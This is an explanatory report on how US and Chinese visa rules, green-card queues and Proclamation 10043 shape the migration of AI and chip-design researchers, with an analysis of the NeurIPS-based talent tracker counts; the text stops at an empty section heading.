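# Talent migration and visa rules in US and Chinese AI and chip design: who moves, who stays, and what it does to research and industry

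## How a researcher gets into the United States or China, and what can be measured

Talent migration is the movement of highly trained people between countries to study and work. In artificial intelligence (AI) and chip design, one of the busiest routes runs from universities in China and India to American graduate schools, and then to American laboratories and companies. Foreign-born people made up 22% of American workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 2024, according to *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program*, an explainer from the National Immigration Forum, which campaigns for more open immigration. The foreign share of new AI graduates is larger. The White House Council of Economic Advisers found that non-citizens earned 40% to 60% of AI-relevant master's degrees over five years and more than half of the relevant doctorates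 since 2003, according to *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand for STEM* (2025) from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington.

Whether such graduates stay depends partly on a sequence of permissions that three federal departments control. The State Department's consulates issue visas abroad. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) admits people at the border, and its agency US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides most applications made inside the country. The Department of Labor checks wages and, for some permanent jobs, whether a qualified American wanted the post.

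### From student visa to first job

Lin, a hypothetical computer science graduate of a Chinese university, has been admitted to a doctoral program at an American university. She needs an F-1, the visa for degree students. The university issues a certificate of eligibility, and Lin applies, pays the fees and attends an interview at a consulate, where one officer decides. The officer must presume that she intends to immigrate until she shows otherwise, and failing to do so is a common reason for refusal. If refused, she could apply again but could not appeal. A 2020 order, Proclamation 10043, separately bars applicants with ties to certain Chinese institutions.

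Money is rarely a problem once Lin arrives, because American departments usually waive tuition for doctoral students in computing and pay them to teach or do research. Her right to stay depends on full-time enrolment, which the university reports to DHS. She needs a valid visa only to enter the country, so if hers expires halfway through the degree, she can carry on studying. But if she then goes home, she has to apply for a new visa to return, and could be refused.

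F-1 students have long been allowed to stay for as long as they are studying, with no fixed departure date, and the university's international office extends the paperwork when a doctorate overruns. In July 2026 DHS published a rule to end this practice. According to guidance from the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, the rule would have limited stays to four years, with USCIS deciding on any extension, and barred graduate students from changing programme or university before they finished. A computer science doctorate usually takes five years or more, so nearly every doctoral student would have needed a federal official's approval partway through. Harvard Magazine's *Court Blocks International Student Visa Rule* (2026) reports that a judge blocked the rule on procedural grounds on 14 September, the day before it was due to start. Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV, in Boston, vacated it in November,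 according to The Dispute Index's *DHS duration of status rule vacated* (2026).

Lin will want a summer internship at a company, which for many doctoral students leads to a job. F-1 students do these internships under Curricular Practical Training, which the university authorises. In August 2026 DHS limited this training to placements that a degree programme requires of all its students. The National Immigration Forum lists Harvard and MIT among the universities that have since paused some authorisations.

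After her degree, Lin can work in her field for twelve months under Optional Practical Training (OPT). She applies and pays, the university recommends her, and USCIS decides. She doesn't need an employer when she applies, but she can't spend more than 90 days out of work. Science and engineering graduates can get a further 24 months, known as STEM OPT, if their employer signs a training plan and checks its staff's right to work through a federal database. If she loses her job, the count of idle days resumes, up to a total of 150 over the three years. DHS is considering a large fee for OPT, which would apply when a graduate has the least bargaining power.

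### A university post or a company job

Lin's next move depends on who hires her. If a university or government laboratory hires her as a postdoctoral researcher, it may use the J-1, an exchange visa. The university sponsors her under the State Department's authority and issues the papers. A consulate, or USCIS if she is already in the country, approves the change. There is no lottery and little cost to the employer. But the J-1 ends with the post, and some holders must then spend two years in their home country before they can get a work visa or permanent residence.

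A company normally uses the H-1B, the visa for jobs that require a degree in a specialty. The employer does all the filing. It certifies to the Department of Labor that it will pay at least the going wage, petitions USCIS and pays the main fees. Companies are "cap-subject", so they compete for 85,000 new visas a year, of which 20,000 are reserved for people with advanced American degrees. When registrations exceed the limit, USCIS holds a lottery, which since 2026 has favoured higher-paid jobs. Universities and non-profit or government research bodies are "cap-exempt" and can file at any time. A postdoctoral researcher on a university-sponsored H-1B who leaves for a company has to enter the lottery like anyone else.

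Lin can usually enter the draw three times during her three years of OPT, so she can try again if she loses in the first year. If she never wins, she must go back to study, find a cap-exempt employer, qualify for another visa or leave. Some companies move employees in this position to an office abroad.

A worker who wins the H-1B lottery can get up to six years, in two periods of three, and depends on the employer throughout. Since 2017, a visa holder who loses the job has had up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. The National Immigration Forum reports that in August 2026 DHS sent the White House a draft rule that would abolish those 60 days. A laid-off engineer would then have to leave almost at once, unless a new employer had already filed a petition.

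### Permanent residence and the queue for it

The usual way to get a green card, which grants permanent residence, also begins with the employer. The employer advertises the job, then applies to the Department of Labor to certify that no qualified American worker was available. The law requires the employer to pay for this stage and forbids passing the cost on. Once the department certifies the application, the employer petitions USCIS to classify Lin in the second employment-based category (EB-2, for people with advanced degrees) or the third (EB-3, for other professionals and skilled workers). The date the department received the application becomes her priority date, which sets her place in the queue. When the queue reaches that date, she files the last form herself.

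Strong candidates have three ways around parts of this:

- The O-1 is a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability. It has no cap and no lottery, and it can be renewed indefinitely. An employer or agent must still file. Short of a major international prize, a scientist has to meet at least three of eight criteria, among them published articles, reviewing other people's work, original contributions of major significance and high pay. A machine-learning researcher with several well-cited papers, some conference reviewing and an industry salary can have a case within a few years of the doctorate.
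- EB-1 is the first employment-based green-card category. It covers people of extraordinary ability, outstanding professors and researchers, and some multinational managers, as the Visa Lawyer Blog's *December Visa Bulletin* (2025) summarises it. Nobody in it needs a labour certification. People of extraordinary ability can petition for themselves, while an outstanding researcher needs an employer with a permanent research post to offer.
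- The national interest waiver removes the job offer and the labour certification from EB-2. Lin would file for herself and argue that her work has substantial merit and national importance, that she is well placed to advance it, and that the country gains by waiving the usual test.

With the waiver, she doesn't need her employer to petition for her, but she still has to wait in the EB-2 queue, which is the longest step for someone born in China or India. Congress limits both the total number of green cards and each country's share. The State Department's *Visa Bulletin July 2026* (2026) lists at least 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, of which no country may take more than 7%, or 9,800 if the total is 140,000. Each of the first three categories gets 28.6% of the supply, which leaves about 2,800 cards per country in each category, including those for spouses and children. Cards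 that other countries leave unused can go to the people at the front of the line, so the number varies from year to year.

The green card ceiling is the same for India as for Luxembourg. H-1B visas have no country limit, and Indians receive most of them, with Chinese-born workers second at 12% in fiscal 2023, according to Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*. So each year far more Indians join the green card queue than can leave it under the law. A person's queue depends on country of birth, so Lin would stay in the Chinese queue even if she became a Canadian citizen, though marrying someone born in a country with a shorter queue could move her into that one.

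Every month the State Department publishes cut-off dates, and only people whose priority date is earlier can receive a card. These were the dates for November 2026, as collected in NoticeWatch's *Visa Bulletin priority dates* (2026):

| Category | Born in mainland China | Born in India | Born in most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | 1 August 2023 | 1 February 2023 | no queue |
| EB-2 | 1 October 2021 | 1 November 2013 | 1 April 2025 |
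| EB-3 | 22 January 2022 | 22 January 2014 | 15 June 2024 |

The Indian dates did not move in December, according to Business Today's *US Visa Bulletin December 2026* (2026). An Indian engineer who gets an EB-2 green card this month therefore joined the line more than thirteen years ago, and a Chinese engineer about five years ago. These dates reflect how long past applicants waited. Someone joining today may wait a longer or shorter time, depending on how many people are already ahead.

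An Indian researcher has much to gain from EB-1 because switching from EB-2 moves the cut-off date forward by more than nine years, compared with less than two for a Chinese applicant. Both can usually keep the priority date from an earlier petition. EB-1 is no longer quick for either group, though. The Chinese cut-off was 22 January 2023 in December 2025 and has advanced by about six months in the eleven months since.

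Once USCIS has approved the employer's petition, an H-1B holder waiting in the queue because of a country limit can keep renewing past the sixth year, three years at a time, until a green card is available. If Lin changes jobs, she generally keeps her priority date, but the new employer has to repeat the certification and the petition. An Indian colleague could spend their entire early career waiting, and a layoff during that time could force them to leave.

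### The Chinese side

Most of the people China tries to attract are Chinese citizens, who need no visa. They negotiate a post, a salary, laboratory money and sometimes housing. National and local governments add recruitment grants, for which the university or company hiring the candidate commonly nominates them. Simon describes a strategy that began with sending students overseas, then concentrated money on a set of elite universities, and has recently put more effort into drawing people back as access to American training narrows. Foreigners need a work permit, for which the employer applies, and a residence permit tied to the job. Few get permanent residence. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a returnee who has become an American citizen is legally a foreigner too. The K visa, introduced in 2025, lets young foreign science and technology graduates enter without an employer.

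### Drain, gain and circulation

Brain drain is a country's loss when people it has educated leave to work elsewhere, and brain gain is the benefit to the country that receives them. Brain circulation is movement in several directions over a career, as people go home or move on with skills and contacts from abroad. All three terms can apply to the same person at different times. Lin counts as brain drain from China in 2032, and as brain circulation if she takes a professorship in Shanghai in 2040.

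The stay rate is the share of foreign graduates of a country's universities who still live there a set number of years later. The retention rate is the share of people with a first degree from a country who now work there. The net gain or loss is the number of researchers working in a country minus the number who took their first degree there. Suppose 100 researchers took first degrees in a country, 60 of them work there now, and 10 people with first degrees from elsewhere have joined them. The retention rate is 60%, and the net loss is 30, because 70 researchers work there and 100 took their first degrees there. The net loss compares two totals at one moment, so it does not show how many people leave each year. It would be the same if 1,000 researchers had left and 970 had come in. Counts of AI conference authors use the first degree in this way, as a stand-in for nationality.

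Good data on movement are scarce. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2026), in *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility*, point out that government records seldom break migrants down by skill, and that some estimates count as migration any population growth that births and deaths don't explain. They instead used LinkedIn's advertising platform to count graduates of 1,504 ranked universities who had moved abroad. The United States had 38.4% of them, and Britain came next with 7.9%. These shares leave out everyone who stayed at home and depend on who keeps a LinkedIn profile. LinkedIn has closed its service in China, so people who went back there are probably undercounted.

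### How many foreign doctorates stay

The United States has better evidence on its own doctoral graduates, because the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical office of the National Science Foundation, surveys them for years after they graduate. NCSES's *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) covers the 44,450 people who earned science and engineering doctorates between 2017 and 2019 while on temporary visas. Of these, 32,650 (73%) still lived in the United States in 2023. The share was 83% for Chinese citizens and 86% for Indian citizens. Together, these two groups made up more than half of those who stayed.

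The newest table, NCSES's *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), adds the stay rate about ten years after the degree. The two right-hand columns come from the previous edition.

| Stay rate (%) | 5 years on, 2017–19 graduates | 10 years on, 2012–14 graduates | 5 years on, 2015–17 graduates | 10 years on, 2010–12 graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | 68 | 71 | 65 |
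| China | 83 | 85 | 88 | 81 |
| India | 86 | 75 | 79 | 77 |
| South Korea | 50 | 45 | 57 | 43 |
| Computing and mathematics | 75 | 76 | 79 | 63 |

Small changes in these figures deserve little weight because they come from a sample. NCSES also warns that changes in how it classifies subjects may make comparisons between editions unreliable for particular fields, which may explain some of the 13-point jump in computing. The five-year and ten-year columns cover different people, so the Chinese figures of 83% and 85% do not mean that anyone came back. The five-point fall in the Chinese five-year rate could be the start of a trend or noise.

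More important, the latest residence count is for February 2023, before the fees and rules of 2025 and 2026. New doctorates' stated plans are a faster indicator. NCSES's *Intention to stay in the U.S. after doctorate receipt* reports that between 71% and 74% of temporary-visa holders in the classes of 2017 to 2019 intended to stay, very close to the 73% who were living in the United States in 2023. The match is encouraging, although the intentions cover all research doctorates and the stay rate covers only science and engineering. The share intending to stay was 76.2% for the class of 2023, which also graduated before the recent rules.

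### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

The stay rates in the table do not, by themselves, show the effect of visa policy. Indians face by far the longest green-card queue but have one of the highest five-year stay rates. South Koreans face no special queue for the main categories, yet half of them leave within about five years. Iranian graduates have a higher stay rate than either group, at 97%. Pay, research funding, politics and family circumstances at home differ greatly between these countries, as do the people who choose to come.

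That last difference is the selection problem. People who move are not a random sample of those who could have moved, and neither are those who stay a random sample of those who came. A rule can change who applies as well as what happens to them. For example, if 1,000 students arrive each year and 800 stay, the stay rate is 80%. If a new restriction deters 300 of those students, 170 of whom would have stayed, then 700 arrive and 630 stay. The stay rate rises to 90% even though 170 fewer researchers stay each year, and someone who looked only at the rate would conclude that the restriction had helped.

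Comparing dates has a further weakness, since other things change in the same years. If fewer Chinese graduates stay after an American rule takes effect, the cause may be the rule, higher salaries at Chinese universities, or a pandemic that closed the border. One remedy is to compare them with a group that lived through the same years but did not face the rule. A study published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours freer immigration, does this for green-card delays by comparing Chinese and Indian doctoral graduates with those from the rest of the world, controlling for economic and scientific conditions in their home countries. Each extra year of delay in the EB-2 green-card category was associated with a Chinese stay rate 2.4 percentage points lower, relative to graduates from the rest of the world. The relative stay rate of Indians fell only when delays were very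 long, and was about 8.9 points lower where the wait reached five and a half years or more.

This is much better evidence than the raw rates, and it is consistent with the table, since a group's stay rate can be high and still be lower than it would have been without the queue. It assumes that, after the controls, Chinese and Indian rates would have moved in step with everyone else's if there had been no delays. The results hold after allowing for a steady trend in each country. However, a sudden change that affected only China or India when their queues lengthened could still look like an effect of the queue.

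Random selection would remove the need for that assumption, and the US H-1B lottery used it until a weighted draw replaced it. Whenever there were too many registrations, the lottery picked among them at random, so the workers who won and those who lost differed, on average, only in their luck.

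## Counting where leading AI researchers work: the NeurIPS author studies of 2019, 2022 and 2025

The best-known figures on where leading AI researchers work are counts, most of which use a single event, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Its reviewers reject about three quarters of the papers submitted each year, and the organisers publish the rest with the authors' names and affiliations. MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, treated those authors as a sample of the field's leading researchers. It released the first Global AI Talent Tracker in 2020, using the 2019 conference, and followed it with MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), on the 2022 conference. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series at Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their edition,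 Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, came out in September 2026 and covers the 2025 conference.

### How the tracker works

For the first two editions, MacroPolo's staff drew accepted papers at random and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, they recorded where each author earned a first degree, where the author had earned or was pursuing the highest degree, the current affiliation, the country of that post, and the country where the institution has its headquarters. If a paper listed several affiliations for one person, staff used the email address on the paper to choose between them. MacroPolo used the first degree to indicate origin and the current affiliation to indicate destination.

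Suppose Lin, the doctoral student with a Chinese first degree, has a paper accepted in her third year in America. The tracker would record her as a Chinese-origin researcher working in the United States, although she is still a student. A friend from Shanghai who went to college in Michigan would count as American, and if he later took a job in Shanghai, he would appear as an American who had moved to China. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner to the tracker, used the location of an author's high school, where known, to limit this error.

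Ma and Yang kept the definitions but collected the data differently. They used OpenReview, the website where authors submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026). AI coding tools helped process the records, and people checked the results. This gave them 10,280 researchers (The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026), or 40% of the 25,677 authors. MacroPolo had 867 researchers for 2022 and 675 for 2019.

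The 2019 figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Matt Sheehan co-wrote the first edition. The other figures come from Carnegie China.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors working in the United States (%) | 59 | 46 | 34 |
| Authors working in China (%) | 11 | 27 | 41 |
| Authors with a first degree from China (%) | 29 | 46 | 57 |
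| China's retention rate (%) | 37 | 57 | 69 |
| Authors in the sample | 675 | 867 | 10,280 |

The American retention rate in 2025 was 89%, the highest that the Carnegie Endowment reports, ahead of South Korea at 77% and Europe at 60%. Nearly all researchers with Indian first degrees worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India, according to MacroPolo. India's share of all authors fell by two percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and the share of Indian-origin researchers working in the United States also fell.

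### Where China's rise came from

In 2025, 57% of the authors had a first degree from China, and 69% of those people worked there, which comes to 39% of all authors. In total, 41% of authors worked in China, so researchers with foreign first degrees made up only a point or two of that share. Another 13% of authors had a first degree from the United States, and 89% of them worked there, which comes to less than 12% of all authors. Since 34% of all authors worked in the United States, about two thirds of those working there had a first degree from another country.

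In 2022, China produced 46% of the authors and kept 57% of them, so 26% of all authors had trained and worked in China. By 2025, that share had risen by 13 points. If China had produced its 2025 share of authors but kept them at the 2022 rate, the result would have been 32.5%, about six points more than in 2022. If it had produced its 2022 share but kept them at the 2025 rate, the result would have been 32%, between five and six points more. The last point or so comes from both numbers rising together. Splitting it equally attributes about seven points to the larger supply of Chinese-origin authors and six to higher retention.

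The even split could come mostly from a single change, rather than from separate changes in Chinese universities and in their graduates' choices. Of every 100 authors in 2022, 46 were Chinese-origin, and 26 of those worked in China. If 18 more Chinese-origin authors working in China were added and nobody else moved, China's retention rate would be 44 out of 64, or 69%, matching the 2025 figure. The Chinese-origin share of all authors would be 64 out of 118, or 54%, close to the actual 57%. The share working in China would rise from 27% to 38%, and the share in the United States would fall from 46% to 39%, even though no American laboratory had lost anyone.

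Some of those 18 people might be graduates who would have gone to Stanford a few years earlier and now stay at Tsinghua, which is retention in the ordinary sense. Others might be researchers who would always have stayed in China and have only recently begun to get papers into NeurIPS, because Chinese research has improved or Chinese laboratories have become more interested in the conference. This second group's migration decisions would not have changed. The author counts cannot separate the two groups, so the rise from 57% to 69% is an upper limit on how much graduates' behaviour has changed only if we assume that the home-based newcomers were previously missing from the conference.

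Students make the 69% rate more uncertain, because the tracker counts a master's student in Beijing as working in China even though she may leave for a doctorate or postdoctoral post abroad. The rate therefore mixes people who have settled in China with people who have not yet had the chance to leave.

### Why a net loss of 1,729 is not a year's departures

Carnegie China also reports that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures compare two totals, not a year's arrivals and departures, and the shares are enough to rebuild them. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives those for place of work to one decimal:

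- United States: 34.2% of 10,280 people is 3,516 who worked there, and 13% is 1,336 who took their first degrees there. The difference is a gain of 2,180.
- China: 40.6% of 10,280 is 4,174 who worked there, and 57% is 5,860 who took their first degrees there. The difference is a loss of 1,686.

These results differ slightly from the published ones because of rounding. Using 13.3% and 57.4% as the shares of first degrees gives 2,149 and 1,727.

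The size of the Chinese loss also depends on how many authors Ma and Yang traced. If they had traced all 25,677 and found the same shares, the loss would have been about 4,300.

Expressing net gains and losses as a share of all authors makes the years easier to compare. China's net loss was 18 percentage points in 2019, 19 in 2022 and about 17 in 2025. It barely changed, even though China's retention rate nearly doubled, because China was producing a much larger share of the authors. The American net gain fell from 39 points in 2019 to 21 in 2025.

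The most quoted figure in the 2026 edition is that 30 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio again counts where people worked in 2025, whenever they arrived. Carnegie China nevertheless describes it as a balance of talent flows, and *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Straits Times, says that for every 30 Chinese researchers in America, "only one in China made the opposite journey".

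The ratio's drop from 46 to 30 probably means very little. About 400 of the 867 authors in the 2022 sample worked in the United States, and 38% of researchers at American organisations that year had Chinese first degrees, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That is roughly 150 people, so a ratio of 46 to 1 implies about three US-origin researchers in China. One more would have cut the ratio to about 35. Some of the three may have been Chinese citizens who returned home after college in the United States. The 2025 ratio is firmer, since a sample of that size would include about 50 US-origin researchers in China.

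### A hundred researchers, six years later

Learning whether people leave requires following the same individuals over time. Sheehan and Zhuang did this with the first edition's sample, in which 100 of the 675 authors were Chinese-origin researchers who studied or worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025 they looked up all 100 again, using the same kinds of public sources.

They found 87 still at American institutions, ten at Chinese companies or universities, and three elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. More than half of the 41 in companies worked for seven of the largest American technology firms, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Of the ten who went to China, two founded start-ups, two took senior roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities.

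Thirteen departures in six years is a loss of about 2.3% a year. Because the group has only 100 people, chance leaves a range of roughly 79% to 92% around the 87%, which includes the 83% five-year stay rate that NCSES found for Chinese doctoral graduates in all sciences. The group had already published at a leading conference by 2019, and the next six years brought a pandemic, a series of visa restrictions and several prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists. KrASIA reports that Sheehan called the result "honestly quite surprising".

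Sheehan and Zhuang defined an American institution by its headquarters, so a researcher who moved from Microsoft's offices near Seattle to its laboratory in Beijing could still be among the 87. Later reports that 87% were still in the United States therefore go slightly beyond the data.

The people already in America mostly stayed, but the American share of authors fell from 59% to 34% because the conference added so many new authors. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, about four times as many, and the Chinese-origin share of authors doubled. If the number of authors grew in line with papers, there were about eight times as many Chinese-origin authors in 2025 as in 2019.

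Of 100 Chinese-origin authors in 2019, 56 were in the United States. If 87% of the 56 stayed, 49 were still there in 2025. By then there were about 800 Chinese-origin authors, and roughly a quarter of them, or 200, were in the United States. That quarter follows from Carnegie China's finding that the Chinese-origin share of US-based authors rose by four points, which takes KrASIA's 38% to about 42%. About 150 of the 700 newcomers were therefore in the United States, or a little over one in five, compared with more than one in two Chinese-origin authors in 2019.

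The American share has fallen almost entirely because of where new researchers go. Sheehan and Zhuang drew the same conclusion from the 2022 edition and found it worrying for the United States. A much smaller proportion of Chinese researchers now come to America, but the 150 newcomers outnumber the original 56, so the common summary that fewer now come needs qualifying. Measured by NeurIPS authors, the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States has grown.

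Returns to China may also have increased. The Economist's own count of the 2025 conference found that 28% of Chinese-origin authors with graduate degrees from abroad had gone back to China, up from 12% in 2019. This does not contradict the follow-up, which covers only people who were at American institutions in 2019. The Economist's group also includes graduates of British, Singaporean and other universities, and people who went home straight after a recent degree. The conference data may exaggerate the increase, because returnees who become professors in China keep sending papers to NeurIPS, while classmates who join secretive American laboratories may stop publishing. The 12% for 2019 probably represents fewer than 20 people.

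### How reliable the counts are

MacroPolo gives a margin of error of seven points for its 2022 sample. This is larger than one would expect for 867 people, but it is about right because co-authors often share a laboratory and so a country, which makes the number of independent draws closer to the 186 papers. The shares working in China and the United States changed by more than this margin, at 14 and 12 points respectively. The change in retention is less certain, because MacroPolo could calculate retention only from the Chinese-origin authors, fewer than half the sample. That puts the margin around ten points, and the rise from 57% to 69% is only just outside it. The even division of China's rise between supply and retention is therefore a best guess, and the true split could lean well to either side.

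The 2025 sample is so large that sampling error is small, but unlike MacroPolo's, it was not drawn at random. It consists of authors with full career histories, which depend on what people chose to enter in their profiles. If researchers at Chinese universities complete their profiles more often than staff at American companies, the sample will overrepresent Chinese universities.

The Economist's count is a useful check on Carnegie China's because it returned to MacroPolo's method, using a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 51% of authors had Chinese first degrees, against Carnegie China's 57%, and that 37% worked at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones, against 41% and 34%. Even if each paper counts as only one independent draw, the margin of error is about four points, so chance does not easily explain the six-point gap in Chinese first degrees.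 The gap fits the suspicion that Carnegie China's sample leans somewhat towards researchers trained in China. The two counts nearly agree on retention, at 68% and 69%. Both also find more authors working in China than in the United States, so China's lead at this conference is fairly well established, though it is probably nearer five points than seven.

Sources also disagree on the 2022 baseline. Carnegie China now puts 46% of that year's authors in the United States and 27% in China, but Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% and 28%. Starting from 42% cuts the decline in the American share by 2025 from 12 points to eight. MacroPolo itself put the Chinese-origin share for 2022 at 47%, one point above Carnegie China's figure.

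One possible reason for the gap is the choice between counting researchers by their employer's headquarters and by where they work. Google has researchers in London and Zurich, and Microsoft has a large laboratory in Beijing. Counting by headquarters adds all of them to the American total and removes the Beijing staff from the Chinese one, which would move both numbers in the direction observed. MacroPolo recorded both countries for every author, and its 2019 study counted Microsoft's Beijing staff as American. Kaiming He and his colleagues wrote their paper on deep residual learning, by one count the most cited research paper of this century, at the Beijing laboratory, according to *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a summary of an article by Ma on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A headquarters count would have placed him in America years before he became a professor at MIT.

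The conference has also grown. MacroPolo described its authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, based on the acceptance rate. That rate has been steady, at 21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022, and Xiamen University's *NeurIPS 2025 showcases cutting-edge AI research* (2025) gives 24.5% for the main track in 2025. But it is a share of submitted papers, and submissions rose from 6,614 in 2019 to 21,575 in 2025. If the whole field has grown as fast, the 2025 authors are as select as before. If the growth came partly from students and laboratories that had not previously submitted, "elite" now covers a wider range of ability, and China's gains may be largest among these newcomers.

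Industrial secrecy also makes the counts understate America's share of leading researchers. As The Economist points out, Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies that release their models openly have less reason to keep research private. Many of the strongest researchers in America work for companies that publish little. Google was the top-ranked institution in 2022, and Peking University was in 2025. Google may have fallen because other institutions do more good research or because its own staff publish less of theirs, and author lists can't distinguish between the two.

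Staff lists give a rough picture of what the conference leaves out. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, but its list included marketing, design and leadership staff. According to a leaked list, half the researchers at Meta's new "superintelligence" laboratory were from China. The Economist's figure for US-based NeurIPS authors is 35%. American companies employ many Chinese-origin researchers, but these numbers are too far apart to tell whether the conference overstates or understates their share.

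The Economist extrapolates the trend and suggests that leading researchers based in China could outnumber those based in America by two to one by 2028. This assumes that the conference will keep growing in the same way, which is doubtful, and that American companies will not cut back further on publishing, which is very doubtful. The forecast is therefore a better guide to future author lists than to where leading researchers will work.

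### Wider and narrower counts

The balance between the two countries depends heavily on how many researchers a study counts. The narrowest counts include only researchers whose papers were among the few that NeurIPS selected for talks. MacroPolo found that ten of the 113 such researchers in 2018 were born in China, and that all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join them. For 2022 it checked all 955 such researchers, about the top 2% by its estimate, and found the United States still well ahead as a place to work.

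Digital Science, a research data company, uses a broad count that includes everyone it considers an active AI researcher. According to The Economist, it finds more of them in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined, although China still trails the West per head of population. The summary of Ma's article in 凤凰网 gives the numbers as 51,000 in China and 14,000 in the United States. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) cites a separate report that puts China's total at 52,000 in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015.

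Digital Science's figure of 14,000 active AI researchers in America is implausibly low. Carnegie China's 34% US share of all NeurIPS authors comes to about 8,800 people, which would mean that more than 60% of America's active AI researchers had a paper at one conference in one year. The equivalent for China is about 20%. Digital Science's definition probably leaves out many Americans, perhaps company staff who seldom publish, so its ratio of nearly four to one should carry less weight than the NeurIPS figures. Students make up 47% of its Chinese total, compared with about 30% in the West, so its count is better evidence of China's future supply of researchers than of its present strength.

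### What might have kept people in China

Ma and Yang suggest that more Chinese-origin researchers work in China because AI jobs there are easier to find and because tighter American visa rules, in particular the 2020 proclamation on Chinese graduate students, make it harder to leave. Ma told The News International that pay at the leading Chinese companies was now "pretty comparable" to Silicon Valley's. Researchers who had recently moved back gave The Economist similar reasons and also mentioned being near their families. Some still thought the American research environment was stronger and complained of long hours at Chinese firms.

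The timing does not favour either explanation. China's retention rate rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022 and by 12 between 2022 and 2025, so the faster rise came before the boom in Chinese AI companies that followed ChatGPT. The proclamation took effect between 2019 and 2022, but so did the pandemic travel bans, which also kept out students whom no visa rule affected. The drop in the American share comes mainly from people at the start of their careers, so the most important decisions are those of new graduates choosing where to do a doctorate. An author count records where those graduates ended up, but not who applied to an American university, who was refused a visa or who never wanted to go.

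## Chinese graduate students: Proclamation 10043 and the proposed fee on a first job

Since 2020, the most important restriction on Chinese graduates who want a research degree in America has been Proclamation 10043, which can prevent them from starting one. In October 2026 the government proposed a second barrier, this one for foreign graduates of every nationality: a fee of $70,000 or more on their first job after the degree.

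### Whom the proclamation covers

President Trump's *Proclamation 10043* suspended entry for certain Chinese citizens seeking an F or J visa to study or do research above undergraduate level. It took effect on 1 June 2020. President Biden kept it, and it lasts until a president ends it.

Proclamation 10043 applies to anyone with a tie to a Chinese organisation that "implements or supports" China's "military-civil fusion strategy". Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of joining civilian and military research and industry so that each can use the other's technology. The proclamation defines it more narrowly, as efforts by or for the Chinese state to obtain foreign technology and divert it to the armed forces. A person has a tie if the organisation now funds them, or if they have ever worked, studied or done research there. There is no time limit, so a degree finished fifteen years ago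 counts.

The main exceptions are for permanent residents, spouses of citizens or permanent residents, people whose entry is in the national interest, and people in fields that would not contribute to the strategy. The last exception is little help in AI or chip design. A State Department fact sheet names AI and semiconductors as covered fields, according to Chodorow Law Offices, an immigration practice that opposes the proclamation.

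### At the consulate

Suppose that Lin, the doctoral applicant, has a computer science degree from Beihang University in Beijing, which has long-standing ties to the defence industry. Her visa application shows where she has studied and worked. The officer has to decide whether Beihang supports the strategy and whether her field contributes to it. The State Department has not published its answer to either question. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021) suggest in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* that a public list would help the Chinese government get around the rule. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

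If the case is unclear, the officer can put it into "administrative processing" while other officials screen it. According to Chodorow Law Offices, the State Department's consular bureau and the National Targeting Center, part of the border agency, do the screening. A delay of a few months can make Lin miss the start of the academic year, even if they eventually approve her.

*A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students*, a CNN story published by KTVZ, describes a quick visa refusal in which the officer stopped asking questions, typed for a minute or two and handed the applicant a paper stamped "PP10043".

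Lin would have almost no way to contest it. The secretary of state has sole discretion over who is covered, the proclamation creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and American courts rarely review visa refusals. She also cannot show that the government is wrong about Beihang without knowing what it has concluded. An applicant refused for failing to prove an intention to return home can reapply with better evidence, but Lin's degree would still be from Beihang. Her best hope is the national-interest exception. AILA's *Delegation of Authority Under PP 10043* (2021) records that in August 2021 the secretary of state delegated that decision to the assistant secretary for consular affairs, who ranks well above the officer who interviews her.

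Students already in the United States face a different risk, because the proclamation told the State Department to consider revoking the visas of people who met the criteria. A student whose visa is revoked can usually carry on studying but needs a new one to return from abroad, so a doctoral student from Beihang has good reason not to go home for a funeral or a conference.

### How many students it stops

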